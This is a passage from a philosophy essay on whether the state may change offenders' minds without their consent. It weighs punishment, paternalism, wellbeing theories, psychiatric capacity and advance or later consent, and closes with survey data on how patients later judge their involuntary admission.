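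The appeal to intention is more convincing for a treatment's main effect. Officials who forced the procedure on Karl would intend to change his feelings, since that is how they would make strangers safer. Guards who lock him up can protect strangers without changing his mind. But governments often want prison to change minds too, and hope that prisoners will feel remorse, or at least be too frightened of prison to offend again. Intention therefore separates treatment from mere containment, but it separates treatment much less clearly from prison as governments use it.

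Giving intention great weight also seems odd when the results are very different. Suppose ten years in prison would leave Karl depressed and less able to concentrate, while the procedure would leave him calmer and otherwise much the same. He could reasonably say that it makes little difference to him whether anyone intended the depression. Intention might be a reason to choose between two equally damaging measures, but it isn't enough to make changing a mind always worse than confining a body. Which is worse depends largely on how much each would change the person.

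### Punishment as a form of respect

Some people would still rather be punished than cured. In 1949, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis published an attack on the idea that sentences should aim only to deter or heal (Koritansky, 2023, *The Moral Basis of Criminal Punishment*). Lewis's *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* argued that this idea seems merciful but deprives every lawbreaker of the rights of a human being.

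Lewis argues that a sentence can be just or unjust only if it is deserved or undeserved. If courts stop asking what offenders deserve, the only remaining questions are whether a measure deters and whether it cures. Those are questions for experts, so ordinary people can no longer protest that a sentence is too harsh. Offenders are then confined until the experts are satisfied, rather than for a fixed term. And if crime is a disease, rulers can call any state of mind a disease and treat it. Lewis feared that they might "cure" Christians, since one school of psychology already regarded religion as a neurosis.

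Lewis thought that well-meaning officials could be worse than greedy ones, because "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end". He also thought compulsory cures insult adults by classing them with "infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals", whereas punishing a man because he ought to have known better treats him as a person.

Soviet psychiatrists later did to Grigorenko much of what Lewis had feared. But in the essay Lewis argues against abandoning desert, and a court could treat offenders while still refusing to do more to them than they deserve. He wrote that "only enormous ill-desert" could justify taking people from their homes and remaking them, which seems to allow that some offenders might deserve it. But while judges can give a worse criminal a longer sentence, nobody knows how large a change of personality someone deserves for two serious assaults.

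Rights could also limit what officials may do to offenders, whether or not anyone deserves punishment. Jill, who carries Ebola, doesn't deserve quarantine, but she still has rights that limit what officials may do to her. Offenders could therefore keep important protections if society abandoned retribution, contrary to the retributivist claim that Shaw describes in *Justice without Moral Responsibility*.

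The American philosopher Herbert Morris went further than Lewis in "Persons and Punishment" (1968), arguing that people have a right to be punished. Pomona College's *The right to punishment*, a set of class notes on the essay, lists its four main claims:

1. There is a right to punishment.
2. It derives from the right to be treated as a person.
3. That underlying right is inalienable and absolute.
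4. Denying it implies denying all other rights.

Morris defends the right to be punished by comparing two imaginary societies. In one, everybody benefits because others refrain from violence and fraud. Someone who breaks the rules enjoys this benefit without accepting the same restraint, and punishment removes the unfair advantage. In the other, officials regard crimes as symptoms and try to cure the people who commit them. They see an assault as something that happened to the attacker, like catching pneumonia. Morris thinks that punishment, unlike therapy, treats people as persons because it lets their choices determine what happens to them and responds to those choices with respect.

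A government might try to satisfy Morris by announcing in advance that anyone convicted of two serious assaults will undergo the procedure. Karl's choices would then determine whether it happened to him, just as they now determine whether he goes to prison. But the procedure would change what he wants to choose in future, while a prison sentence leaves him to decide what to make of it. This difference is a good reason to punish Karl before considering anything else, but like the appeal to desert, it is less helpful once he has served his sentence.

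Morris's argument protects the Karl with no victims much better. If violence is only a symptom, doctors have no reason to wait for it before treating him. In a system of punishment, the state must wait until he has committed a crime.

### What forced treatment is supposed to express

Shaw's objection that forced treatment expresses disrespect applies to the mind as well as the body. She argues that this disrespect makes such treatment wrong even when it doesn't wrongly infringe any right. *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives* (De Marco and Douglas, 2021) treats a disrespectful act as one that conveys something both negative and false about a person, then considers what forced treatment might convey.

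Changing offenders' minds without their consent might convey that they can't reason properly. De Marco and Douglas answer that giving someone a drug for one type of crime implies at most a narrow fault, such as an inability to respond to certain reasons in certain situations. That implication may be true, especially of people with several convictions who have had thorough psychological tests and for whom other kinds of rehabilitation have failed. Karl understands his situation, so it would be false to imply that he can't reason, though he may be unable to control his temper.

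Giving offenders drugs without their consent might convey that the state needn't listen to them, although they can speak at their trials and appeal afterwards. Officials could also let them influence which drug they get, how it is given and how often. They wouldn't have the final say, but neither do people who are fined or imprisoned.

A more serious possibility is that forced treatment implies that an offender's rights over his body and mind have become weak enough for the state to override. De Marco and Douglas argue that if his rights really are that weak, the implication is true and therefore not disrespectful. If his rights are stronger, the treatment already wrongs him by infringing them. Shaw would have to prove that infringement before she could show that the treatment was disrespectful, and once she had, she wouldn't need the point about disrespect.

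De Marco and Douglas doubt that a limited forced treatment implies that the offender has no such rights at all. That implication would be false even if the state were justified in overriding those rights. A state that imposes drugs to reduce sex drive but would never impose surgical castration evidently thinks that offenders keep some rights over their bodies, just as a state that imprisons people but won't chain them to chairs evidently thinks that they keep some right to move.

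Shaw also argues that a new practice can take its meaning from older ones. If so, forced treatment might still express the contempt shown in past abuses, even if doctors carried it out carefully. De Marco and Douglas reply that prison would then express the contempt shown in the use of the stocks and the ball and chain. Few people who object to forced treatment would accept that all imprisonment is wrong for this reason.

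Their dilemma is a strong reply to the claim that disrespect alone makes every forced treatment wrong. It is weaker against the more modest claims that disrespect could make an existing wrong worse and that a true message can be degrading. For example, a nurse who announces to a waiting room that a patient is incontinent humiliates him, even though it's true. Officials could avoid that kind of disrespect by treating people privately and explaining their reasons, but avoiding it would be much harder if guards had to hold a man down while a doctor changed how he felt.

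### Is it worse to take something away?

Hamza Bendelladj and Aleksandr Panin used their talent to create SpyEye, a program that stole money from people's bank accounts and caused estimated losses of nearly a billion dollars. Holmen asks whether a state with the right technology could stop hackers like these by making them unable to do complex mathematics. Shaw thinks it would be "abhorrent" to damage people's brains to remove their skills. Holmen replies that the main objections don't rule it out, assuming the treatment is safe, minimally invasive and reversible.

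One objection is that the treatment would make offenders less able to run their own lives. Holmen answers that a hacker whose exceptional concentration fell to an average level would be as autonomous as an average person. Losing a single skill might matter even less. People with pure alexia lose the ability to read after a brain injury, but some can otherwise think as well as before. Another objection is that the loss would disrupt the story offenders use to understand who they are. Holmen thinks they could include the court's order in that story, much as stroke patients usually understand why they have lost their speech.

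The comparison with average people shows that the hacker would still be autonomous, but not that he would have lost little. A court that damaged a sprinter's leg so that she ran at average speed would seriously harm her, even though most people run no faster. The hacker would also lose honest careers and perhaps the activity he most enjoyed. If the state could keep him away from computers instead, he would still have his talent when the state trusted him again.

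It seems more useful to ask what people could still do and value after a change to their minds than whether the change added or removed something. Removing a capacity is often worse than adding one because it leaves a person with fewer options. However, a heroin user who loses his craving may gain far more choices than he loses, and a man who suddenly acquires intense empathy may find his old memories unbearable.

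Karl's procedure might remove his capacity for rage, or it might leave him able to feel rage and give him the self-control not to act on it. Both versions could reduce his risk to 5%. But a man who can't get angry may not stand up for himself when somebody cheats or attacks him. So if the two versions were equally safe for everyone else, giving him self-control would interfere less with his mind.

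## Can the person's own happiness justify it?

Suppose Karl no longer attacks anyone. He lives alone, rates his life at 2 out of 10 and still refuses the procedure that would raise it to 7. Because he is no longer a danger to others, anyone who wants to change him by force has to appeal to his own good.

### Mill and his critics

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to protect other people. "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant," he wrote. Mill wanted people to do more for one another. Under his rule, friends may reason with Karl or beg him to accept help, but they may not tie him down for his own sake.

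Mill thought that adults usually know their own interests better than officials do, and that living in one's own way has value even when it isn't the best way. The first reason doesn't apply to Karl, because we have stipulated that the procedure would make him happier, but the second still does.

Gerald Dworkin replied in "Paternalism" (1972) that respect for free choice can sometimes support interference. Mill himself denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, since the sale would end their freedom. Dworkin extended this reasoning to some choices that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as taking a drug that destroys the ability to think. But Karl can reverse his refusal at any time by accepting the procedure. The procedure itself may be irreversible, so Dworkin's concern for future choices is at least as strong a reason against forcing it on him as for it.

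The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, which lets others step in when a person's choice is not voluntary enough. He demanded more voluntariness when the risk was greater or the harm irreversible. Otherwise, he wrote, a man's life "belongs to him and to no one else". Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, writes that Feinberg thought a benefit people would not voluntarily seek is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition.

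In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) objects with a variation on Mill's damaged bridge. A calm, intelligent woman who wants to live has the same information about the bridge as we do, but has miscalculated and thinks it will hold. Her choice to cross is about as voluntary as choices ever are, yet surely we should stop her. Feinberg could answer that such a great risk requires an even more voluntary choice. Grill replies that whatever degree of voluntariness Feinberg requires, one more tiny piece of information could turn a clearly justified rescue into a clearly unjustified one.

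*Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum, 2024) adapts another case, which comes from Arneson. Tom is a competent young man who wants to kill himself over a disappointment, perhaps because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted. He knows he will probably change his mind, but he doesn't care. Most people would think it right to stop him.

These cases make an absolute ban on hard paternalism difficult to accept, but they give less support to changing Karl. The woman at the bridge wants to live, so stopping her serves her own aim. Tom expects his wish to pass, and restraining him for a few days would leave him the same person. Karl has no such aim or expectation, and the procedure would change his character.

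Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends hard paternalism more broadly, including a ban on cigarettes. Conly argues from psychological research that people make predictable mistakes that more care and willpower won't fix. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, her aim is to help people achieve their own goals. A smoker who wants a long life has chosen a bad way to get one. If Karl wants to be happy but irrationally fears clinics, he resembles the smoker. If he understands that he would be happier but cares more about staying as he is, he isn't mistaken about how to get what he wants, and Conly's argument gives no reason to force him.

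### What makes a life go well?

Even people who accept hard paternalism have to show that the procedure would be good for Karl. Whether it would be good for him depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Desire theorists say that a life goes well when people get what they want. Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

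Hedonists have the simplest case for the procedure. Suppose Karl lives another 40 years, and we add up his yearly ratings as a rough measure of pleasure. Without the procedure, his total would be 80. If the shock of being forced reduced his first year to 0 and each later year was a 7, his total would be 273. The ratings are imperfect evidence of pleasure, because someone can be proud of a life that is mostly tiring and stressful. But Karl is angry and miserable nearly all the time, so the procedure would very probably make him feel better.

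Hedonism would also favour a drug that left Karl blissful but unable to care about anyone, as long as the bliss lasted. Many people think such a life would be bad for him. The same doubt arises about the experience machine, an imagined device that gives people pleasant illusions. A rise from 2 to 7 is therefore stronger evidence of a benefit if we also know how Karl would spend his days.

According to objective-list theories, the procedure could benefit Karl by allowing him to keep a friend or finish a training course, since most lists include such things. Dore‐Horgan argues that a treatment for impulsive aggression can benefit even people with no diagnosed disorder, because it gives them more control over how they respond to provocation. But most lists also include running one's own life, and forcing the procedure on Karl would damage that good. He might still gain overall if the interference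 happened once and left him better able to carry out his decisions. Van Oosterum points out how hard it is to settle which goods belong on the list, and someone who ranks self-direction far above friendship could reasonably conclude that Karl would be worse off.

### When treatment changes what a person wants

Desire theories give no clear answer, because the procedure would change the desires used to judge its success. Suppose Karl now wants to be left alone, to be feared and to take revenge for old grievances. After the procedure, he would want friends, steady work and a quiet home. These invented scores out of 10 show how well each life would satisfy each set of desires.

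| | Measured by his present desires | Measured by his new desires |
|---|---:|---:|
| Karl stays as he is | 2 | 1 |
| Karl undergoes the procedure | 1 | 7 |

The procedure makes the person's life slightly worse judged by his present desires, but much better judged by his new ones. A desire theorist needs a further reason to prefer one set of desires to the other.

Counting only present desires would protect Karl, but it seems too strict. A boy who longs to lead a gang may grow up to be a contented nurse, and it would be odd to say that his life went badly because he never led the gang.

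Another method measures each life by the desires the person has while living it. This compares Karl's present 2 with his future 7, so it strongly favours the procedure. But it makes benefiting people too easy. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but makes people wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which they can always get. If wellbeing were the total of satisfied desires, addiction to this drug would be a great benefit, yet almost nobody would want it. Giving people desires that are easier to satisfy is like raising pupils' marks by setting an easier exam, which doesn't mean they have learned more.

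Parfit suggested counting only people's preferences about how their lives should go as a whole. This handles the drug example, because most of us would prefer a whole life without the addiction. It doesn't settle Karl's case, because he prefers, for his life as a whole, to remain as he is, while the changed Karl might prefer to have had the procedure years earlier. Asking what Karl would want if he were fully informed has a similar problem. He already knows the figures, but if full information also means knowing what calm feels like, he may have to be calm before he can answer.

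Changing someone's desires without permission may take something from them even if their new life goes well. Birks, in *Paternalism as Punishment*, imagines secretly hypnotising a political philosopher into becoming a tap dancer. The dancer may be happy and successful, but the hypnotist has ended a project the philosopher chose, which Birks says one might regard as a harm in one respect. Karl could make the same complaint if he has built his life around his anger. But anger is less obviously a project than philosophy is, and if he merely suffers from it, losing it frustrates little that he cares about.

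### Wants that adapt to circumstances

Philosophers and economists worried about unreliable desires long before they discussed brain treatments. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after Aesop's fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning that people stop wanting what they can't have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

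The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen did not believe they were so much healthier than the widowers. He thought they had become used to expecting little. A government that relied on their answers would have concluded they needed no help.

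Karl's refusal could also be adaptive. After years without friends, he may have decided that friendship is worthless, and people who want to change him could use this to discount what he says. But the same doubt would apply to his contentment after the procedure. If he rated his life at 7 in the same bare room, with no more company or freedom than before, the procedure might only have stopped him wanting what he still lacked. His rating would be more convincing if the procedure had given him friends and work that he could not manage before.

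Discounting every preference that hardship has shaped would also mean ignoring poor and oppressed people, who most need to be heard. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that development workers should improve people's options and deliberate with them about what they want, instead of assuming they cannot choose for themselves. For Karl this would mean offering him company, work and decent housing, then asking him again. If he still refused, his refusal would be harder to explain as sour grapes.

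### How psychiatry justifies treatment without consent

Doctors treat some people against their will for their own good, usually on the grounds that the patients cannot make the decision themselves. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains why the ability to decide matters by comparing two hospital patients who refuse a feeding tube. One has had a stroke, understands the operation and thinks it isn't worth the risk. His refusal works like an order, and the doctor should not weigh it against the benefits of the tube, because the purpose of the order is to exclude those benefits from her decision. Groll calls a will with this role "structurally decisive".

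The other patient is confused about where he is and believes the doctor is conspiring against him. He cannot give such an order, so someone else has to decide what would be best for him. But his wishes are still part of what is good for him. Repeatedly forcing dialysis on a terrified man might harm him more than the kidney disease, and Groll thinks even a confused person may benefit from shaping his own life as far as possible. His refusal can therefore outweigh everything else, but only because following it would be better for him.

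The psychotic Karl is in a similar position to the confused patient. Doctors may act for his good, but they have to count his fear of them as a harm of treatment and weigh it against the terror that his delusions cause him without treatment.

Many mental health laws rely partly on a test of danger instead of capacity, and the two tests cover different people. A harmless woman with severe dementia may be unable to decide about antibiotics, so a capacity test lets doctors treat her, while a test of danger to others does not. A man with a mental disorder may fully understand his treatment and still threaten his neighbour. The Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors in England and Wales to detain some patients like him to protect others. The psychiatrist George Szmukler and the lawyer John Dawson have proposed replacing such laws with a single law, based on capacity, that covers both physical and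 mental illness. Northern Ireland passed a law along these lines in 2016.

A doctor can examine a man's capacity to make a particular decision now by talking to him, but even good tools predict badly whether he will be dangerous later. The tests also justify different things. If a man is dangerous, locking him up already protects the people outside, so treating him as well needs a further reason, which is often his own good. Dore‐Horgan notes that, under the official guidance on England's Act, doctors should use community treatment orders, which require some patients to follow treatment after they leave hospital, only where there is reasonable evidence that the patient will benefit.

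Misery takes away someone's capacity only when it prevents them from making the decision, as severe depression sometimes does. A depressed woman may be able to repeat that a treatment helps most patients but be too hopeless to believe it might help her, or she may think she deserves to suffer. Karl accepts that he would probably reach 7. He refuses because he doesn't want to become a calm man, and he can explain why.

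Feinberg listed strong emotion among the things that make a choice less voluntary, so a soft paternalist could still argue that Karl's anger distorts his refusal. That would be a good reason to ignore a refusal he shouted during a ten-minute rage, since others could wait and ask him again once he was calm. But Karl has been angry for years, and there is no calmer period in which to ask him. Mark and Ervin's patient first agreed to surgery while electrodes were keeping him calm, and nobody had shown that a choice made in that mood was the one that should count. If doctors treated Karl's refusal as proof that he lacked the capacity to refuse, every unhappy person would have the right to accept help but not to refuse it. Some patients later approve of forced treatment, but their approval is evidence that it helped them, not that they lacked capacity when they refused it.

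### Can two insufficient reasons add up?

Now suppose that Karl is dangerous again. Perhaps neither his own good nor the safety of strangers justifies the procedure alone, but the two together do. Lawmakers and scholars have argued this way about real treatments. Gostin, in *Compulsory Treatment for Drug-dependent Persons*, supports a compulsory programme partly on the grounds that it benefits both the drug user and society.

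Grill defends this kind of addition with the case of a stuntwoman whose stunt endangers her own health and poses a small risk to a passer-by who hasn't agreed to it. Her liberty is a strong reason to let her go ahead, and it outweighs the risk to the passer-by alone. But it doesn't outweigh that risk and the risk to her own health together, so Grill thinks we should stop her. She might even agree about how much her health matters and disagree only about the passer-by.

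Suppose the reasons against forcing the procedure on Karl weigh 10, the safety of strangers weighs 8 and his own happiness weighs 5. The reasons for the procedure total 13, so it would be justified. If the happiness he has refused counts for only half, the total is 10.5, still just enough. If it counts for nothing, the total is 8 and the procedure is wrong. Mill's phrase "not a sufficient warrant" allows Karl's good to count for something, but many of Mill's followers think it should count for nothing once a competent person has refused.

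Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, gives the best argument for leaving the person's own happiness out of the justification. Bob will die without a medicine that doctors can give only as a gas, and he competently refuses it because his religion forbids one of its ingredients. Pumping the gas into his room to save his life would clearly wrong him. In a second version, Bob has only a back injury and can't be moved in time, but Dave in the next bed wants the gas and will develop a lifelong debilitating condition without it. Parry thinks it may be permissible to release the gas for Dave, even though Bob will breathe it too.

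In both versions the doctor overrides Bob's control of his body. Saving a life is a greater good than preventing Dave's condition, yet only preventing Dave's condition seems able to justify using the gas. Parry's explanation is that people have a power over their own good, much as they do over their property. By refusing a benefit, Bob stops others from using it to justify what they do to him, but he has no such power over Dave's good. On this view, Karl's extra five points of happiness don't count toward justifying the change to his mind, though the safety of strangers still does.

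Van Oosterum finds it mysterious that people could own the reasons that concern them. He also argues that the view is too strong. Tom, who wants to die over a rabbit, has competently refused help. If his refusal removed his good from consideration, no paternalistic reason could justify stopping him. Van Oosterum would instead weigh people's autonomy against their wellbeing, and usually give autonomy more weight.

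Tom's case suggests that a refused benefit can still count for something. But Parry's two cases suggest that it counts for much less than a benefit to someone else, which weakens the combined argument. Karl's happiness could then settle the matter only if the other reasons were already close to balanced.

They are rarely that close when humane confinement is available. The safety of strangers favors the procedure only to the extent that it protects them better than confinement would. If confinement protects them almost as well, that reason might weigh 1 instead of 8. Adding all 5 points for Karl's happiness would give only 6, well short of 10. The combined argument is much stronger when Karl is too violent for any humane prison to hold safely.

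The argument also affects men whom the procedure changes without making anyone safer. Among a hundred men like Karl, the procedure would stop about 55 from seriously hurting someone and make no difference to anyone's safety in the other 45 cases. Officials can cite the happiness of those 45 as a justification only if a benefit counts when the person has refused it. Otherwise, the safety gained from changing the 55 has to justify changing all hundred.

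Karl's good could instead help officials choose between measures they have already justified on other grounds. Dore‐Horgan's requirement that forced treatments should benefit the people who receive them, for example, limits what the state may do but doesn't give it a reason to act. Karl's refusal of the procedure is no objection to this limit, because if officials were going to force one of two equally effective drugs on him, he would presumably want the one that left him happier.

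Birks goes further and argues that the state may sometimes punish offenders by benefiting them against their will, for example by taking away their cigarettes or making them read good books. Such measures are still punishments because they are unpleasant or frustrate the offender's plans, even if he ends up better off. Birks thinks the wrongdoing that permits the state to harm an offender can also permit paternalism towards him. This might allow a court to choose the procedure over an equally severe prison term. The argument would not justify the procedure once Karl had served his sentence, or if he had never hurt anyone. The court would also have to be sure that remaking his character was no more severe than the punishment he deserved.

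## Can likely agreement or later gratitude replace consent?

A surgeon may operate on a woman knocked unconscious in a car crash, even though she can't consent at the time. The surgeon might justify this by pointing to a card in her purse that accepts treatment in advance, by saying that she would agree if she could speak, or by predicting that she will be glad when she wakes. Philosophers call these advance, hypothetical and subsequent consent. But Karl, unlike the woman, has the capacity to decide and clearly refuses the procedure. Any substitute for his consent would therefore have to override his refusal.

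### Instructions given in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder want a similar arrangement with their doctors. They know from past episodes that they will refuse medication once they become manic, so while well they write an instruction to treat them anyway. Dutch law has allowed such self-binding directives since 2008. Tania Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 British people with bipolar disorder favoured the idea, mostly because they thought illness distorted their decisions.

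Joel Feinberg thought that such an instruction, if fully voluntary, should be binding even if the person later objects, because people are entitled to decide their own future. Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, thinks this goes too far. In New Jersey, gamblers can ask casinos to ban them for one year, five years or life, and they can't withdraw the request during that time. Husak imagines that Smith, who chose a lifetime ban, tells a casino manager years later that he has overcome his problem and would like to place a small bet. Smith may have signed only to keep a wife who has since left him. People also predict their future wishes badly. Many young adults say they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but want to go on living when they have one.

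Husak thinks advance consent makes no difference. He compares Smith with Jones, who is exactly like him but never signed anything, and concludes that the manager should treat both men alike. Odysseus's crew would likewise have been right to keep him tied up without any orders, since nobody should let a madman steer. That seems right about Odysseus. But Jones, unlike Smith, could complain that his gambling was none of the manager's business, because he never asked for the manager's help. Husak partly concedes this by allowing that consent may affect who is entitled to interfere.

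A directive would matter most for the psychotic Karl. Suppose he had signed one between episodes, when he could see that the voices were not real. Treatment would return him to the state of mind in which he signed, and he would have chosen the doctors who stepped in. The sane Karl has not signed a directive. Even if he had asked at 20 to be changed if he ever became violent, at 35 he would be in Smith's position. He would have had capacity at both ages, and at 35 he would know more about his life.

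Advance consent also adds little where the only aim is to protect others. Husak imagines two equally dangerous men. One fears that he will molest children and asks officials to remove him from playgrounds, while the other has made no such request. Officials should remove both. However, it is doubtful that they may alter a dangerous man's brain without his consent, so advance consent could make more difference in that case.

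### What a psychopath has reason to accept

Hypothetical consent is useful evidence about people who can't speak for themselves, but it doesn't bind anyone. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. Similarly, even if a calmer Karl would accept the procedure, that doesn't mean he has accepted it.

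A more ambitious argument tries to show that some people are already committed to accepting treatment, whatever they say. It concerns psychopaths, who feel little empathy or remorse and often exploit others. *The Moral Bioenhancement of Psychopaths* (Baccarini and Malatesti, 2017) defends compulsory moral bioenhancement for them, which means using biomedical means to make their motives or conduct morally better. The argument runs roughly as follows.

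1. A moral or political rule must be justifiable to everyone over whom it claims authority.
2. To justify a rule to someone, we should start from that person's own beliefs and preferences. The philosopher Gerald Gaus calls this open justification. The person doesn't have to endorse the conclusion.
3. Psychopaths want the people they deal with not to be psychopathic. They therefore have reason to demand moral bioenhancement for other psychopaths with whom they must cooperate.
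4. A person who demands something of others must accept it too, unless she can justify to them a relevant difference between her case and theirs.
5. A psychopath has no such difference to offer, so compulsory bioenhancement is justified to her as well.

Sirgiovanni and Garasic (2020), in *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths*, argue against the fourth step. They say psychopaths live by a "Dark Rule", which permits them to treat others in ways they wouldn't like to be treated. In one brain-imaging study, psychopaths responded normally when they imagined themselves in pain and abnormally when they imagined someone else in pain. A psychopath could therefore, without contradiction, want other psychopaths changed and herself left alone.

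This objection shows what the psychopath wants, but the fourth step requires a difference that she could justify to other people. "I am me and they are not" won't persuade them, and she may not care whether it does. If she doesn't, the fourth step is a moral demand from outside her own system of reasons, and the argument is no longer an open justification. Baccarini and Malatesti could insist that the demand applies to everyone. That may be true, but the argument would then rely much less on her supposed agreement.

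She could also satisfy the fourth step and still refuse. Suppose she accepts a rule that imprisons every psychopath, including her, who attacks people, and rejects any rule that alters their brains. She treats all psychopaths alike, and prison protects her from the violent ones. Prison wouldn't give her more trustworthy business partners, which matters because Baccarini and Malatesti are thinking partly of people she has to cooperate with. But she might reasonably prefer dealing with some untrustworthy people to being changed herself.

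Karl could take the same position. He isn't described as a psychopath, but he presumably wants protection from other violent men. He can say that the state should lock up anyone who does what he did and leave their minds alone. A thief who wants the police to catch other thieves can't fairly complain when they catch him, but he hasn't agreed to every other measure that would stop him stealing.

Sirgiovanni and Garasic add that psychopaths' rational judgement is usually intact, so a lack of capacity can't justify forcing treatment on them. The traits on the standard checklist for psychopathy also appear in many people who have committed no crime, including some politicians, lawyers and businessmen. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* discusses the neuroscientist James Fallon, who found that his own brain scan fitted the psychopathic pattern and thinks a good childhood kept him from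 violence. A government would have to test the whole population to find everyone like him, and the people it labelled psychopaths might suffer even if it never treated them.

*Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* also considers a psychopathic offender who refuses treatment even though he understands that it would improve his chances of early release. His willingness to accept a lower chance of early release suggests that staying as he is, or not letting the state improve him, is central to who he is. An actual refusal like this is much better evidence of what he accepts than an argument about what he ought to accept. Karl's refusal also means giving up a happier life and what might be his best chance of avoiding long confinement.

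### Approval afterwards

Parents often tell protesting children that they will be grateful one day. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin described this kind of paternalism as a wager that the child will later see its wisdom. *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) built a general theory of paternalism on consent. According to *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979), Carter's theory requires the person to agree to the interference beforehand, consent to it afterward, or be disposed afterward to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information.

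The obvious objection is that a treatment might produce its own approval. Suppose a drug turned Karl into an obedient servant and also made him delighted to have taken it. If later approval were enough, the drug would be justified, and so would anything else that made people grateful for it. In her 1974 thesis, *A justification of paternalism*, Carter had already excluded consent gained by "warping" the person's preferences. But it is hard to say which changes warp preferences and which improve them.

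Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that the objections to subsequent consent apply equally to prior consent. Brainwashing someone into agreeing to an operation doesn't make the operation permissible, yet nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless, only that consent doesn't count when it is caused in the wrong way. Chwang would also discount later approval if the treatment produced it by bypassing the person's reasoning. By contrast, when a passer-by drags Mill's stranger off the damaged bridge, the stranger's reasoning is unaffected, and he can judge the rescue for himself.

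Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for your ruined belongings. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. So if a changed Karl says "I'm much happier now", he hasn't yet said whether the officials wronged him, and they would have to ask him that separately.

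Husak argues that even a sincere answer would come too late, because officials need to know whether the procedure is justified before they carry it out. He adds that later approval often isn't consent. If a man's wife leaves him and he then meets someone he loves more, he may come to think she did him a favour, but he didn't consent to her leaving. Chwang replies to the first point that a bank can properly lend money today because it reasonably expects repayment, and officials could likewise act on a well-founded prediction of approval. However, the bank's borrowers have agreed to repay, whereas Karl hasn't agreed to anything.

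A man who forces sex on a woman commits rape even if he correctly predicts that she will approve later. In discussing rape, Chwang suggests that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent given earlier or later. Those rules should probably also cover a procedure that remakes someone's feelings and desires, since it may be at least as intimate and its effects could last for the rest of the person's life.

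### Can we exclude approval that the treatment caused?

A rule that counts approval only if the treatment didn't cause it excludes too much if taken literally. If antipsychotics free the psychotic Karl from his delusions and he then thanks his doctors, his approval seems to count for a lot. Yet the drugs helped cause it, since he could not have seen that the doctors meant well while he believed they were plotting against him.

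A better test is whether the approval depends on how things went. Once Karl has recovered, he can look at his medical notes, talk to the people he attacked and notice that nobody was plotting. If the doctors had been plotting, or the drugs had left him numb, he would presumably have condemned the treatment. The obedient servant would have approved in either case, so his approval isn't evidence of whether the drug was good for him.

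This test excludes the crudest frauds but doesn't settle the sane Karl's case. After the procedure, he could judge it intelligently. He could notice that he has friends and that nobody fears him, and he might complain if it had ruined his memory. But before the procedure, he knew that he would be happier and still preferred to remain an angry man. If he now thinks calm is worth more than staying as he was, the procedure may have changed how much he values each without teaching him anything. Carter's exclusion of warped preferences would then apply, even if his new values were better.

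Years of anger may have shaped his earlier refusal too, but defenders of the procedure need his later approval to outweigh it. If each opinion only reflects the state of mind that produced it, neither outweighs the other. The officials would then have to rely on their own view of which life is better, which is the paternalism that subsequent consent was supposed to avoid.

### How patients later judge their admission

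Psychiatrists sometimes defend forced treatment with what the review *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls the "Thank you" test. The review cites studies in which between 33% and 81% of patients later thought their involuntary admission was justified or the treatment was beneficial. The range is wide partly because researchers asked different questions at different times.

In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues used the same question in eleven European countries. They interviewed 2,326 patients within a week of admission and later asked them to rate, from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right), how they now saw their admission. If every score above 5 counts as approval, 55% approved after one month and 63% after three. Approval at three months ranged from 46% to 86% across countries. A score of 10 was given by 24% of patients, and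 a 0 by 13%.

A linked English study followed patients from 22 hospitals for a year. Only 40% of those it reached at one year thought their admission was justified. In both studies, researchers interviewed only about half of the eligible patients at the start, and many of those later dropped out. The last column below shows the range of possible approval rates, from the rate if every patient who dropped out had disapproved to the rate if every one had approved.

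| Study and time | First interviewed | Interviewed again | Approved | Possible range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Eleven countries, one month | 2,326 | 1,809 | 55% | 43–65% |
| Eleven countries, three months | 2,326 | 1,613 | 63% | 44–74% |
| England, one year | 778 | 396 | 40% | 20–69% |

The true figures are unlikely to be at either extreme, because the patients who dropped out resembled the others on most recorded characteristics. But patients who are angry about their treatment may be less willing to talk to researchers. The English results also show no sign that gratitude keeps growing. Priebe and colleagues report that half of the patients at 20 of the English hospitals approved after three months, compared with 40% at a year, though the two groups were not identical.

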